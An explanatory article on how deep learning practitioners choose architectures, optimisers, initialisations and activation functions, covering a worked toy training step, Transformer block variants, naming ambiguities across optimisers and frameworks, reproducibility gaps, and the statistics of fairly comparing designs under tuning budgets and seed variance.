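# Choosing architectures, optimisers, initialisations and activation functions in deep learning, and how the choices are justified

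## The design choices in training a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the function's outputs come close to the desired ones, such as the right label for a photograph or the next word of a text. A program makes these adjustments, but people have to make several choices first. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that turns the input into an output, and an activation function, a nonlinear function that acts inside a layer. They also choose an initialisation, the rule that sets the weights before training, and an optimiser, the rule that changes them during training. Philipp (2021) wrote in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient* that gradient methods can set millions of weights at once after someone has specified an architecture and an initialisation.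 But no known architecture does well on every task, so someone still has to choose one.

### One training step

A toy network with two inputs, a hidden layer of two units, and one output is enough to show where each choice enters. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct output is 2.

The weights need starting values. If they all start at zero, every unit outputs zero, and the calculation described below gives no direction in which to move any weight, so the weights never change. Practitioners usually draw small random numbers instead, and the initialisation determines how large they tend to be. Suppose the draw gives the first hidden unit the weights 0.5 and 0.25, the second 0.5 and −0.5, and the output unit 0.5 and 0.8.

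Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights and adds up the results. The first hidden unit gets 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the second gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The hidden layer then applies an activation function. ReLU, a common one, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer passes on 1 and 0. Without some nonlinear function here, the two layers could compute only what one layer can, since a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.5. The architecture is everything about this calculation that holds before the weights have values, such as the choice of one hidden layer with two units, each connected to both inputs.

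The loss measures how wrong the output is. Squared error, a simple version, gives (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25. The gradient of a weight is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight rises, and it can be calculated for every weight in a single backward pass through the layers, using calculus. The output weight on the first hidden unit has a gradient of −3, so raising it lowers the loss. That unit's own two weights have gradients of −1.5 and −3. The other three weights have a gradient of zero because ReLU set the second hidden unit's output to zero for this input. A different activation function might have given that unit a nonzero output.

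The optimiser uses these gradients to update the weights. Plain gradient descent subtracts from each weight its gradient times a fixed number, the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, the three active weights rise to 0.8, 0.65 and 0.55, the output becomes 1.4, and the loss drops from 2.25 to 0.36. At 0.01, the loss falls only to about 2.05. At 1, the output rises to 29.75 and the loss to about 770. One more step at that rate pushes the first hidden unit below zero, where the second already was. ReLU then outputs zero for both, all the gradients become zero, and the network can no longer learn. Its loss stays at 4, worse than where it began. Practitioners say that a run that blows up like this has diverged.

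AdamW, long the default optimiser, scales each weight's step according to that weight's recent gradients. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would move all three active weights by about 0.1 on this first step, whatever the size of their gradients. The same learning rate therefore produces different step sizes with different optimisers.

Real training repeats the step thousands of times, each time averaging the gradients over many examples. The number of examples per step is the batch size. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven optimisers on language models. In the shortest runs of the smallest model, AdamW got its best result with batches of 128 text sequences. Each sequence was 4,096 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, so every step averaged over roughly half a million tokens. Most recipes also include weight decay, which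 shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep the weights from growing without limit.

### Inside a Transformer block

Most language models are Transformers. A program cuts the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (512 in the smallest model Wen and colleagues trained). A stack of blocks then revises the vectors in sequence, and the network uses the final vectors to compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave the actual next token.

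Attention, the first of a block's two main parts, moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens before it, converts the match scores into proportions that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. This means a token such as "it" can receive information from the noun it refers to, many words back. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel with different weights.

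The feed-forward layer comes next. It is a larger version of the toy network and processes each token separately. It widens the vector (from 512 numbers to 2,048 in the same small model), applies the activation function, and narrows the vector again.

A residual connection adds the output of each part to its input vector instead of replacing it, which gives gradients a direct route back through dozens of blocks. Normalisation rescales the vectors to a standard size. Designers also choose where to apply it, and *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (2025) lists the main options. In its terminology, "pre-norm" normalises the input to each part, "post-norm" normalises the running vector after each addition, and "peri-norm" normalises both the input and the output of each part.

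Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, describe the LLaMA models' version of the block as the most widely used in practice. In this version, several heads share keys and values, a rotation of the queries and keys encodes each token's position, and the feed-forward layer uses the SwiGLU activation function. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, picks out the same changes between GPT-2 (2019) and the models of 2024 and 2025, and remarks on how similar the overall structure has stayed.

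The architectures look similar in a diagram, but designers have changed almost every part. The changes in this table all come from the model cards collected in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Place | LLaMA-style block | A departure in a recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of attention | All earlier tokens | Marin's base model: only every fourth layer reads the full text, the others a window of 2,048 tokens |
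| Attention itself | In every block | Qwen3.8-27B: 48 of 64 layers use Gated DeltaNet, which carries a running summary forward |
| Position | Rotation in every layer | Domyn Edge: rotation only in the layers with a short window |
| Normalisation | Before each part | Domyn Edge: before and after each part |
| Residual connection | One running vector per token | Tencent Hy4: four parallel streams |
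| Feed-forward layer | One, used for every token | Marin's base model: a mixture of experts |
| Order of the stack | Each layer runs once | GLM-5.4: 28 of its 78 layers run twice |

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward layer with many, called experts, and adds a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The network can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Marin's model has about 535 billion weights and uses about 23 billion of them per token.

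### The vocabulary of settings and tests

A hyperparameter is any setting that the designer chooses and the network does not learn during training. Examples include the learning rate, the batch size, the strength of weight decay, the number of layers and the width of each layer.

Researchers judge a setting by its validation loss, which is the loss on data held back from training. The setting with the lowest training loss may not have the lowest validation loss. Seo and colleagues trained networks on a text collection so small that each run went through it about seven times, and a network can lower its training loss by memorising text it sees repeatedly. In one of their set-ups, the training loss was lowest at a learning rate of 1.0 and the validation loss was lowest at 0.1. These rates look large because that set-up divides them by the width of the layer.

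Validation loss is only an indirect measure of usefulness, so many studies add a downstream evaluation, which tests the trained model on tasks people care about. *ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform for architecture research that uses both. The platform trains each proposed design and a baseline, the existing method to beat, on the same data. The first phase compares their validation loss, averaged over eleven kinds of text. The second trains larger models for longer and tests them on mathematical reasoning, question answering and long documents.

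An ablation removes or swaps one component to measure its effect. The result can be misleading if the networks being compared start with different weights in the components they share. This can happen even when both use the same seed, the number that fixes the random parts of a training run. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes an ablation that removed some position-related terms from attention and kept the seed the same. Of the 140 weight arrays the two networks shared, 53 started out different because the program that built the smaller network drew its random numbers in another order. The experiment had suggested that removing the terms strongly changed how much the network gained from one way of presenting the data over another, with an estimate of −0.69. After the researchers copied the shared weights across by hand, the estimate was +0.07, with an uncertainty range that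 included zero. The network still did worse without the terms.

### Why no choice stands alone

That ablation went wrong because a change to the architecture also changed the initialisation. Choices interact in more ordinary ways too, and the clearest case is the learning rate. Wen and colleagues trained a Transformer with 130 million weights using AdamW, and again using Lion, an optimiser that needs less memory. They first looked for good values of all the hyperparameters for each optimiser, then varied one at a time. These are the validation losses at the learning rates they report:

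| Learning rate | AdamW | Lion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | – | 3.579 |
| 0.001 | – | 3.549 |
| 0.002 | – | 3.552 |
| 0.004 | 3.550 | 7.806 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 | 7.828 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 | – |
| 0.032 | 7.781 | – |

A loss of 3.5 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. A loss of 7.8 corresponds to about 2,400 tokens, so those runs failed. AdamW does best at a learning rate of 0.008, where Lion is useless, but at a rate that suits it, Lion comes within 0.02 of AdamW's loss. Someone who swapped Lion into a good AdamW recipe and changed nothing else would therefore wrongly report that Lion does not work. The two optimisers need different rates for roughly the reason given in the toy example. Lion moves every weight by the full learning rate at every step, while AdamW usually moves it by less. Google's tuning guide, *A scientific approach to improving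 model performance*, treats the learning rates of two optimisers as different hyperparameters with the same name, because the values that work are often orders of magnitude apart.

A learning rate of 0.008 does not suit AdamW in general either. On a model four times the size, with a training recipe that Wen and colleagues had retuned, AdamW reached a loss of 3.110 at a rate of 0.004 and failed at 0.008. Removing weight decay barely changed the small model's loss (3.545 against 3.529), but it made training fail on the larger model, as did halving the batch size. The small model was sensitive to the length of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises to its peak. With 500 warm-up steps instead of 2,000, its loss ended at 7.452.

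The architecture also affects the best learning rate. Under the standard rule for setting weights, Seo and colleagues found that a pure Transformer's best rate fell from 0.003 to 0.0003 as they widened its layers from 256 numbers to 1,024. Some evidence suggests that architecture affects the choice of optimiser too. In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026), giving a small GPT-2 model 6 wider attention heads instead of 12 changed which optimiser ranked first. But the paper ranked optimisers by how the network's internal representations grow with its size, and that ranking may not match a ranking by loss.

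Whether Lion is better than AdamW therefore depends on the architecture, its size and the other settings. A new component has to be tested within a recipe, and it starts at a disadvantage if that recipe was developed around its predecessor.

Theory offers limited help in designing a network. Philipp complained in 2021 that the field lacked general methods for predicting, from an architecture's definition alone, how it would perform after training. Intuition about architectures is also still weak, at least in AI models. On *ArchitectureIQ* (2026), a benchmark of 500 questions about which training run will turn out best, the leading models were right on 85–87% of the questions that varied only the optimiser and on 58–61% of those that varied only the architecture. The companies that train the largest models have presumably learned from their own failures, but Wang and colleagues point out that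 their public reports rarely record which ideas they abandoned, or why. Anyone choosing an architecture, optimiser, initialisation and activation function must therefore justify the combination with partial evidence about parts that affect one another.

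## How many options there are and why designs are hard to describe

Nobody has a complete list of the options, but several people have tried to compile one for activation functions or for optimisers.

### Counting the options

*Three Decades of Activations* (Kunc and Kléma, 2024) lists 400 activation functions. The largest earlier review Kunc and Kléma found had just over 70. They left out functions that work on complex numbers and other special kinds, so people have published more than 400. But many of the listed functions differ from an older one only in a constant. For instance, the survey includes versions of the arctangent divided by π, by Euler's number and by the golden ratio. Kunc and Kléma did not test the functions against one another.

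*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020) lists more than a hundred optimisers and over 20 families of schedules for changing the learning rate during training. Most of the optimisers are recent. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (Altinel, 2025) dates 25 well-known ones, and only three are from before 2011. The software library pytorch-optimizer offered 60 optimisers in one release and 108 in a later one. In 2026 the open catalogue zij reached 740 methods.

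The rise from about 100 to 740 overstates the growth, because zij counts more kinds of technique as methods, including ways of limiting the size of gradients and special rules for weight decay. Schmidt and colleagues deliberately left out techniques that can be added to any optimiser.

The number of possible architectures is unlimited, because depth and width can be any whole number. Even at a fixed size, the seven changes to the LLaMA-style block in the table above would give 2⁷ = 128 designs if each could be made or left out independently.

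Narrowing each of the four choices to ten options still leaves 10,000 combinations. At an hour per training run, one machine would need about fourteen months to try them all. Each combination also needs hyperparameters, and trying three values for each of five hyperparameters means 243 settings per combination. That brings the total to 2.43 million runs, or about 277 years. Changing one choice at a time takes only 37 runs, one for a starting design and nine for the alternatives to each choice. But this method is sure to find the best combination only if the choices do not affect one another, and the results for AdamW and Lion show that they do.

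The benchmark by Schmidt and colleagues shows roughly how much computing it takes to compare optimisers. They cut their list to fifteen popular optimisers and tested each on eight problems with four learning-rate schedules. Each of these 480 cases comes to 112 runs: 75 to search for good hyperparameters, 10 with the default values, and 27 to repeat the best settings with other seeds. At the run times they give for the optimiser Adam, AdamW's predecessor, the total of 53,760 runs would take one graphics processor of the type they timed about eleven years. Testing a hundred optimisers in the same way would take it over seventy years. The problems were also small, and the slowest took five and a half hours per run.

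Practitioners have tried far fewer designs than this. According to Ithapu, Ravi and Singh (2017), in *On architectural choices in deep learning*, people at the time usually took a network from the literature and tried perhaps a few dozen modified versions on a small data set. On a large data set, they generally used the biggest model that fitted in memory. They had few guidelines on how many designs to try or when to stop.

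### Why the number keeps growing

A new optimiser takes little work to propose because it can be a small edit to an old one. *OmniOpt* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) splits an optimiser's update into five stages: selecting which weights get which treatment, transforming the gradient, updating the memory of past gradients, building a step from that memory, and applying any final scaling or weight decay. Most of the methods it surveys do something distinctive in only one or two of these stages and leave the others at their defaults. One 2024 entry in zij's *first order* list has a title that offers better training "with One Line of Code". Ten versions of each stage would allow 100,000 optimisers.

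Researchers modify popular methods the most. Muon, a matrix-based optimiser, appeared in 2024. The *first order* list has at least fifteen entries from 2025 and 2026 with "Muon" in their names, including NuMuon, MiMuon, HTMuon and Muon+. It lists code for only seven of them.

Publishing habits probably add to the number of options. A new method is easier to publish than a finding that a change did nothing, and this can mislead readers even when every researcher is honest. Suppose 100 groups each test a different useless change, and five see a convincing improvement by chance. If only those five publish, the literature will contain five successes and no failures. Independent tests could correct the record, but Schmidt and colleagues noted that most optimisers had been evaluated only in the paper that introduced them. They also noted that nobody proposing an optimiser could be expected to compare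 it with every earlier one. They argued that "there are now enough optimizers" and that research should aim for significant improvements instead of small variations.

Hardware affects which options researchers adopt. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Hooker used the title phrase for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are an example. Researchers had the main training method by the 1980s, but neural networks became dominant only after graphics processors, made for video games, turned out to be good at the matrix multiplications that the networks need.

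The computation required also affects individual design choices. Second-order optimisers use the rate at which the gradient changes, which can give better steps but takes far more computation. Altinel gives this extra computation as the main reason researchers have concentrated on methods that use only the gradient. Activation functions with complicated formulas slow a network down, although Kunc and Kléma note that efficient implementations can recover some of the lost speed.

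The default optimiser also influences which architectures people keep. People who invent an architecture usually train it with the standard optimiser. If AdamW trains it badly, they may drop it, even if another optimiser would have trained it well. A small change to a Transformer is much easier to get working, because it can use existing fast code and a proven training recipe. This may be why there are so many variants and so few radically different designs. In 2021, Philipp observed that automated search programs also ended up close to existing architectures, which were often decades old.

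### One name, several algorithms

There are so many methods that some have the same name or differ only in capitalisation. In the list by Schmidt and colleagues, ADAS and AdaS are different methods, as are SAdam and Sadam, and GADAM and Gadam. pytorch-optimizer offers both Apollo and APOLLO, which are unrelated. The name ASGD refers to two methods even with the same capitals. In zij, it is a method from 1992 that averages the weights over many steps. In pytorch-optimizer, it comes from a paper called *Adaptive Gradient Descent without Descent*.

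A reader can sort out these collisions by looking up the papers, but this is harder when everyone agrees on the name and the algorithms still differ. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). It divides m by the square root of v to set the step, and a tiny number, ε, prevents division by zero. The original Adam paper adds ε after taking the root, so the step is proportional to m / (√v + ε). Altinel adds it before, which gives m / √(v + ε), with the same default value of 10⁻⁸. When a weight's gradients are around 0.01, the two formulas give almost the same answer. When they are around a millionth, the original gives about 0.99 and Altinel's version about 0.01, so Altinel's version moves the weight roughly 99 times less.

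If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator in Adam's update is nearly the same for every weight. Adam then no longer adapts its steps to each weight and behaves like gradient descent with averaged gradients. For this reason, Schmidt and colleagues describe Adam as several optimisers, depending on which hyperparameters the user tunes.

"Weight decay" can also refer to two different ways of keeping weights small. The older way is an L2 penalty, which adds a term to the loss that grows with the square of each weight. This adds λw to the gradient of a weight w, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In plain gradient descent, this shrinks every weight by the same fraction at each step, but Adam divides λw by √v along with the rest of the gradient. If two weights both equal 1 and have typical gradients of 1 and 0.01, then with λ = 0.0001 the penalty shrinks the first by about 0.0001 times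 the learning rate and the second by about 0.01 times the learning rate, a hundred times as much. AdamW applies the shrinkage separately, after the division, so both weights shrink equally. PyTorch, a widely used software framework, offers both optimisers and calls the setting `weight_decay` in each, so "Adam with a weight decay of 0.0001" in a paper could refer to either.

Frameworks also fill in whatever the user does not specify, and their defaults differ, so two people who follow the same incomplete description in different frameworks can train different networks. Adam's ε is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch and 10⁻⁷ in Keras, another framework. For a layer that narrows 2,048 numbers to 512, like the one in the small Transformer described earlier, PyTorch by default draws the starting weights from between −0.022 and 0.022, and Keras from between −0.048 and 0.048.

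Libraries introduce further differences when they rewrite a method. The developer of pytorch-optimizer says it reimplements methods from the original papers, with changes for speed and memory. Most such changes are presumably harmless, but a user cannot tell from a method's name whether they are.

### Several names, one function

Researchers also often propose activation functions that already exist. Kunc and Kléma name five that were presented as new but were already in the literature, including "bounded ReLU" and "truncated rectified". They blame the lack of a full list and say they have come across such rediscoveries themselves. Other functions are nearly the same as each other. SiLU multiplies its input by the sigmoid of that input. The sigmoid (σ) is an S-shaped function whose output lies between 0 and 1. Swish does the same as SiLU but includes one extra number that the network learns.

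Some activation functions that look new are equivalent to an old function with different training settings. One example in the survey is the shifted and scaled sigmoid, σ(a(z − b)), where z is a unit's weighted sum plus a bias, an adjustable constant. Its inventors used a = 0.02 and b = 600. An ordinary sigmoid unit can compute the same output if its weights are 0.02 times as large and its bias is changed to match, so the new function does not let the network represent anything new.

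It does change the training. With plain gradient descent, the unit learns exactly like an ordinary sigmoid unit with starting weights 50 times smaller, a starting bias of −12 instead of 0, and a learning rate 2,500 times lower. (The learning rate is multiplied by 0.02² because the scaling acts once on the gradient and again on the resulting step.) A paper could correctly describe this either as a new activation function or as an old one with an unusual initialisation and learning rate.

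Optimisers overlap in similar ways. According to Altinel, batch, stochastic and mini-batch gradient descent all follow one update rule and differ only in how much data they use per step. Such overlaps would be easier to spot if papers shared a notation. Schmidt and colleagues write the learning rate as α, while Altinel writes it as η. In Altinel's review, γ controls how long past gradients keep their influence, but in the benchmark's tables it is an unrelated setting of the AMSBound optimiser. *A Summary Sheet of Optimization in Deep Learning* rewrites over 100 methods in a single notation. However, a common notation does not show which methods are interchangeable. Li and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from a method's name whether it acts at the same stage of the update as another, or whether the two would work together.

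The terms people use for whole designs are even less exact. Philipp criticised advice such as "avoid exploding gradients" (gradients that grow as they pass back through the layers) because it can mean very different things depending on how one measures the growth. Suppose we take the toy network from the previous section, double the first hidden unit's two weights and halve the output weight attached to it. The output for that example is still 0.5, and with ReLU the output stays the same for every other input too. But the gradient of the output weight goes from −3 to −6 and the gradient of the unit's first weight from −1.5 to −0.75, so the ratio between them rises from 2 to 8.

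### What papers leave out

Papers often don't state which optimiser or activation function they used. Gong and Chen (2024), in *Deep Configuration Performance Learning*, reviewed 99 studies that used deep learning to predict how a program's settings affect its performance, such as its running time. They found that 48 did not state the optimiser and 48 did not state the activation function. In one summary box they write that these studies failed to justify the choices, but their detailed counts are of studies that did not report them. They also found that 51 studies gave no reason for the type of network they used.

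The studies that reported their choices used seven optimisers and five activation functions. Someone trying to reproduce a study that did not report them might therefore face 35 possible pairs before even considering the learning rate. Adam with ReLU would be the obvious guess, as these were the most common, but if the attempt failed, they could not tell whether the guess or the original result was wrong. Of all 99 studies, 63 relied on human judgement to tune their hyperparameters, which is hard for anyone else to repeat. The studies come from a specialised area of software engineering, so the figures may not hold for deep learning as a whole.

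Even a stated choice can be unusable. Kunc and Kléma left out a function called n-sigmoid because the formula in its paper did not seem to be the one its inventors intended. Another paper used the sinc function without specifying which of the two common definitions applied, so Kunc and Kléma had to work it out from the derivative.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured how much such gaps matter. Raff had tried to reproduce 255 papers by writing new code from their text, without the original code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. Papers that specified their hyperparameters were more likely to be reproducible. So were papers whose authors answered questions by email, which suggests that only the authors had some of the necessary information. A failure does not prove that a result was false, because Raff may have misread the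 paper or made a mistake in the code.

AI agents can now do this kind of work, which makes it practical to check far more papers. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues, was an early test in which agents had to reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks, but that score is a poor guide to the much stronger agents of late 2026. The more lasting lesson is that the published text alone was not a sufficient specification, even for prominent papers from a leading conference. The researchers gave the agents a list of clarifications with each paper, prepared with its authors' help.

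### What a full description contains

To describe a design fully, researchers need to publish more than its name and its best result:

| Item | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Code, with the versions of all libraries | Which algorithm the name refers to, such as where Adam adds ε |
| Configuration, including settings left at their defaults | Whether two designs differed only in the component under test |
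| Seeds, with a result for each | Whether the reported result was typical or lucky |
| Search ranges and the number of settings tried | Whether each method had a fair chance to find good hyperparameters |
| Failed runs | How easily training breaks down near the recommended settings |

The researchers' code answers most questions about what they did, but rerunning it is a weaker test than Raff's because any mistake in the code will be repeated. Writing new code from the description tests whether the idea works when someone else implements it, and the original code then helps to explain any difference in the results.

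Matching seeds can also give false reassurance, because two networks can have the same seed but different starting weights, as in the ablation described earlier. Publishing the starting weights would have revealed the difference.

Search ranges are easy to leave out because they do not appear in the final recipe. Schmidt and colleagues published theirs. For both Adam and plain gradient descent, they drew learning rates between 0.0001 and 1, with each tenfold interval equally likely. That range covers four such intervals, so the smallest search, with 25 trials, put only about six trials in each. For Adam, those six also had to cover different values of two other hyperparameters. If a method works well only within a narrow range of settings, a search this small could easily miss those settings, and readers who know the search range can take that into account.

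They also reported that when they repeated the best settings from each search with ten seeds, about 0.5% of the runs diverged, most often with plain gradient descent. In a separate test of plain gradient descent on a small network, there was a band of learning rates at which some seeds trained well and others diverged. Slightly lower rates worked just as well and were stable. Someone who saw only the best run might have copied a learning rate from that band.

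## What a fair comparison of two designs requires

Reporting only the best run also distorts comparisons between designs, because the gap between two designs' best results depends partly on how many settings researchers tried for each. Luck, the number of designs tested and the choice of measure can also make an equal or worse design look better. A short calculation gives the rough size of each effect.

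### Unequal tuning

Suppose two designs are equally good, and that with randomly chosen hyperparameters the accuracy of each is normally distributed with a mean of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the best of 10 results is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. A researcher who tries 10 settings for the old design and 100 for the new one can expect to report about 83.1% for the old and 85.0% for the new. This difference of about one standard deviation comes entirely from the extra tuning. The new design will have the higher reported accuracy in 91% of such comparisons, because it has 100 of the 110 results and each is equally likely to be the best.

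Performance has a limit, so extra tuning eventually stops helping. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimate that after M random trials, the expected distance from the best achievable loss shrinks in proportion to M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of hyperparameters that effectively matter. Running ten times as many trials therefore cuts the distance to about a third if γ is 4, and to a hundredth if γ is 1.

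They also found that small models are the hardest to tune, which is a problem because researchers test most new designs on them. For a model with 4 million weights, 7.9% of random settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for a model with 134 million. At those rates, four trials have a 73% chance of finding such a setting for the larger model but only a 28% chance for the smaller one, which needs 16 trials to reach 73%. They were able to fit an accurate scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data) to their small models with 256 settings per size, but 4 or 16 were too few to get a usable one.

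People who invent a design usually spend more time tuning it than tuning the baseline, which makes the baseline easier to beat. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only the learning rate of a common AdamW recipe made training about twice as fast.

### Counting the cost of tuning

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the expected best result for every tuning budget up to the one they used. This needs no extra training, because the results of a single random search are enough. Let F(v) be the share of those results that are at most v, and G(v) the share that are below v. The expected best of n trials is then the sum, over all the results v, of

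v × (F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ).

The part in brackets is the probability that the best of n draws is exactly v. Suppose a search gave accuracies of 50, 70 and 80. For n = 1 the formula gives their mean, 66.7. For n = 2 the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the result is 73.3.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimate is biased downwards, because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice. Averaging over pairs of different runs instead gives 76.7 in the example. The bias is smaller when a search has many more trials than the budget in question.

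Which of two designs performs better can depend on how many tuning trials each gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than about 10 trials, and the neural network was better with more. Two groups that ran different numbers of trials could therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

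Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, argue that an optimiser should be judged partly by how hard it is to tune. In an invented example, optimiser E reaches 90% accuracy at 2% of its settings, F reaches 85% at 30% of its settings, and both get 70% at all other settings. After 10 random trials, the expected best accuracy is 73.7% for E and 84.6% for F. After 100 trials, it is 87.3% for E and 85.0% for F. A comparison of the best possible results would rank E first, although someone who could run only 10 trials would usually do better with F.

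Teja S and colleagues tested optimisers on nine tasks and found that Adam with only its learning rate tuned was the most likely to give the best result at every tuning budget. They contrast this with Choi and colleagues' argument that an optimiser which includes another as a special case should never do worse once it is tuned well enough. Both can be right, because Choi and colleagues asked what an optimiser can achieve, while Teja S and colleagues asked what a user with a limited budget should expect.

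### Differences between seeds

Even with fixed hyperparameters, results vary with the seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured this on a language model with 300 million weights, using five runs for each estimate. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two sources added independent noise, the last figure would be about 0.0105. A small change to either seems enough to cause most of the variation, so fixing only one removes little of it.

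With a standard deviation of 0.0082, two runs of the same design differ by about 0.009 on average. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, give a threshold for telling a real difference from noise. If each design has k runs and the standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂, the averages should differ by at least

1.645 × √((σ₁² + σ₂²) / k)

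to keep the chance of a false positive at 5%. At 0.0082 for both designs, this comes to 0.019 for one run each, 0.011 for three and 0.006 for ten.

*Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026) compares NorMuon, a variant of Muon, with SF-NorMuon, which has no planned learning-rate schedule. On a model with 125 million weights, three seeds gave losses of 3.292, 3.305 and 3.304 for NorMuon and 3.318, 3.320 and 3.316 for SF-NorMuon. The averages differ by 0.018, more than the 0.007 or so that the formula requires. Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well, but even a t-test, which accounts for this, requires only about 0.012. NorMuon was therefore better at this size. For the largest model, with 772 million weights, repeating every configuration would have taken too much compute. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*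 (2026) notes that repeated seeds are uncommon in comparisons at this scale, and cites two comparisons on models of 1 to 8 billion weights that used a single run per method.

Repeating a run with new starting weights also captures only part of the variation in results. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each, on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. How the examples were split into training and test sets caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the data. Randomness in the hyperparameter search mattered roughly as much as the starting weights, but researchers usually search once and repeat only the final run.

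Those repeats are not independent, since they all share whatever was lucky or unlucky about that one search. If single runs have variance V and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of k runs is

V/k + ρV(k − 1)/k.

At ρ = 0.5, ten runs reduce the variance to 0.55V and a hundred runs to 0.505V. More runs cannot reduce it below 0.5V, the variance that two fully independent repeats would give. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this in practice. On the task where varying only the starting weights helped most, even many runs gave an estimate no better than two repeats of the whole procedure, including the search. Also varying the data split and the other random elements gave much better estimates on most tasks and took no more computation.

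They then simulated how often different rules lead to wrong conclusions. One rule compared single runs and declared a winner if the gap was at least as large as a typical published improvement. It produced false positives about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of real improvements. They recommend running both designs on many data splits, counting how often one beats the other, and accepting the new design only if its win rate is clearly above 50% and could plausibly be above 75%. With 50 splits, this rule produced about 5% false positives and missed about 30% of real improvements.

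### Testing many designs at once

If a study tests 19 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, assuming the tests are independent. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared 19 modified Transformers with one baseline in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*. Their tests shared that baseline, so the true figure is probably somewhat lower.

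The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 19 tests, the threshold for each is 0.05/19, or 0.26%, which keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less even when the tests are related. A result must then lie about 3.0 standard deviations from the baseline instead of 1.96. One of the designs, which normalises the queries and keys in attention, scored 2.5 standard deviations above the baseline. A difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 1.2% of tests, so the design would pass if it were the only one tested. Correcting for 19 tests multiplies the 1.2% to 23%, so the design fails the 5% limit.

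The correction makes real improvements harder to detect. If a change improves the score by 2.5 standard deviations, a single run has about a 71% chance of passing the ordinary threshold and a 31% chance of passing the corrected one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ran this design with three seeds and compared it with three runs of the baseline, which gave a p-value of 0.015. They say the number of designs in the study does not affect such a test. But they chose to repeat this design because it was among the strongest, and the three runs appear to include the one that made it look strong. Using only new seeds would have avoided that problem.

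Readers can apply the correction only if they know how many designs the researchers tried, including any they left out of the paper.

### Measuring the wrong thing

A statistically sound comparison can still use the wrong measure, and validation loss is sometimes a poor guide to performance on tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 (39%) on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. On CoQA, a question-answering task, which of two training collections seemed better for a given loss also depended on whether the researchers measured that loss on ordinary web text or on computer code.

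Those models had different training data, and loss may be a better guide when the data are the same. Lourie and colleagues (2026) compared pre-norm and post-norm Transformers trained on the same text, and on several tasks the two designs had similar accuracy when their loss was equal. The results of Zhao and colleagues show that this does not hold for every change to the architecture. One design that altered attention and another that altered the residual connections both scored about 6 points below the baseline, averaged over twelve tasks, although the first had a loss only 3% above the baseline and the second 13% above it. A third design, which replaced the proportions in attention with separate scores that need not add up to one, had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline but scored 16 points below it.

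Scores on test tasks are also noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, the choice of questions alone gives its score a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. The random seed used in training adds more variation. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, in which accuracy on most benchmarks varied greatly, even when only the starting weights differed. An average over many tasks varies less. For Zhao and colleagues' baseline, its standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.2 points.

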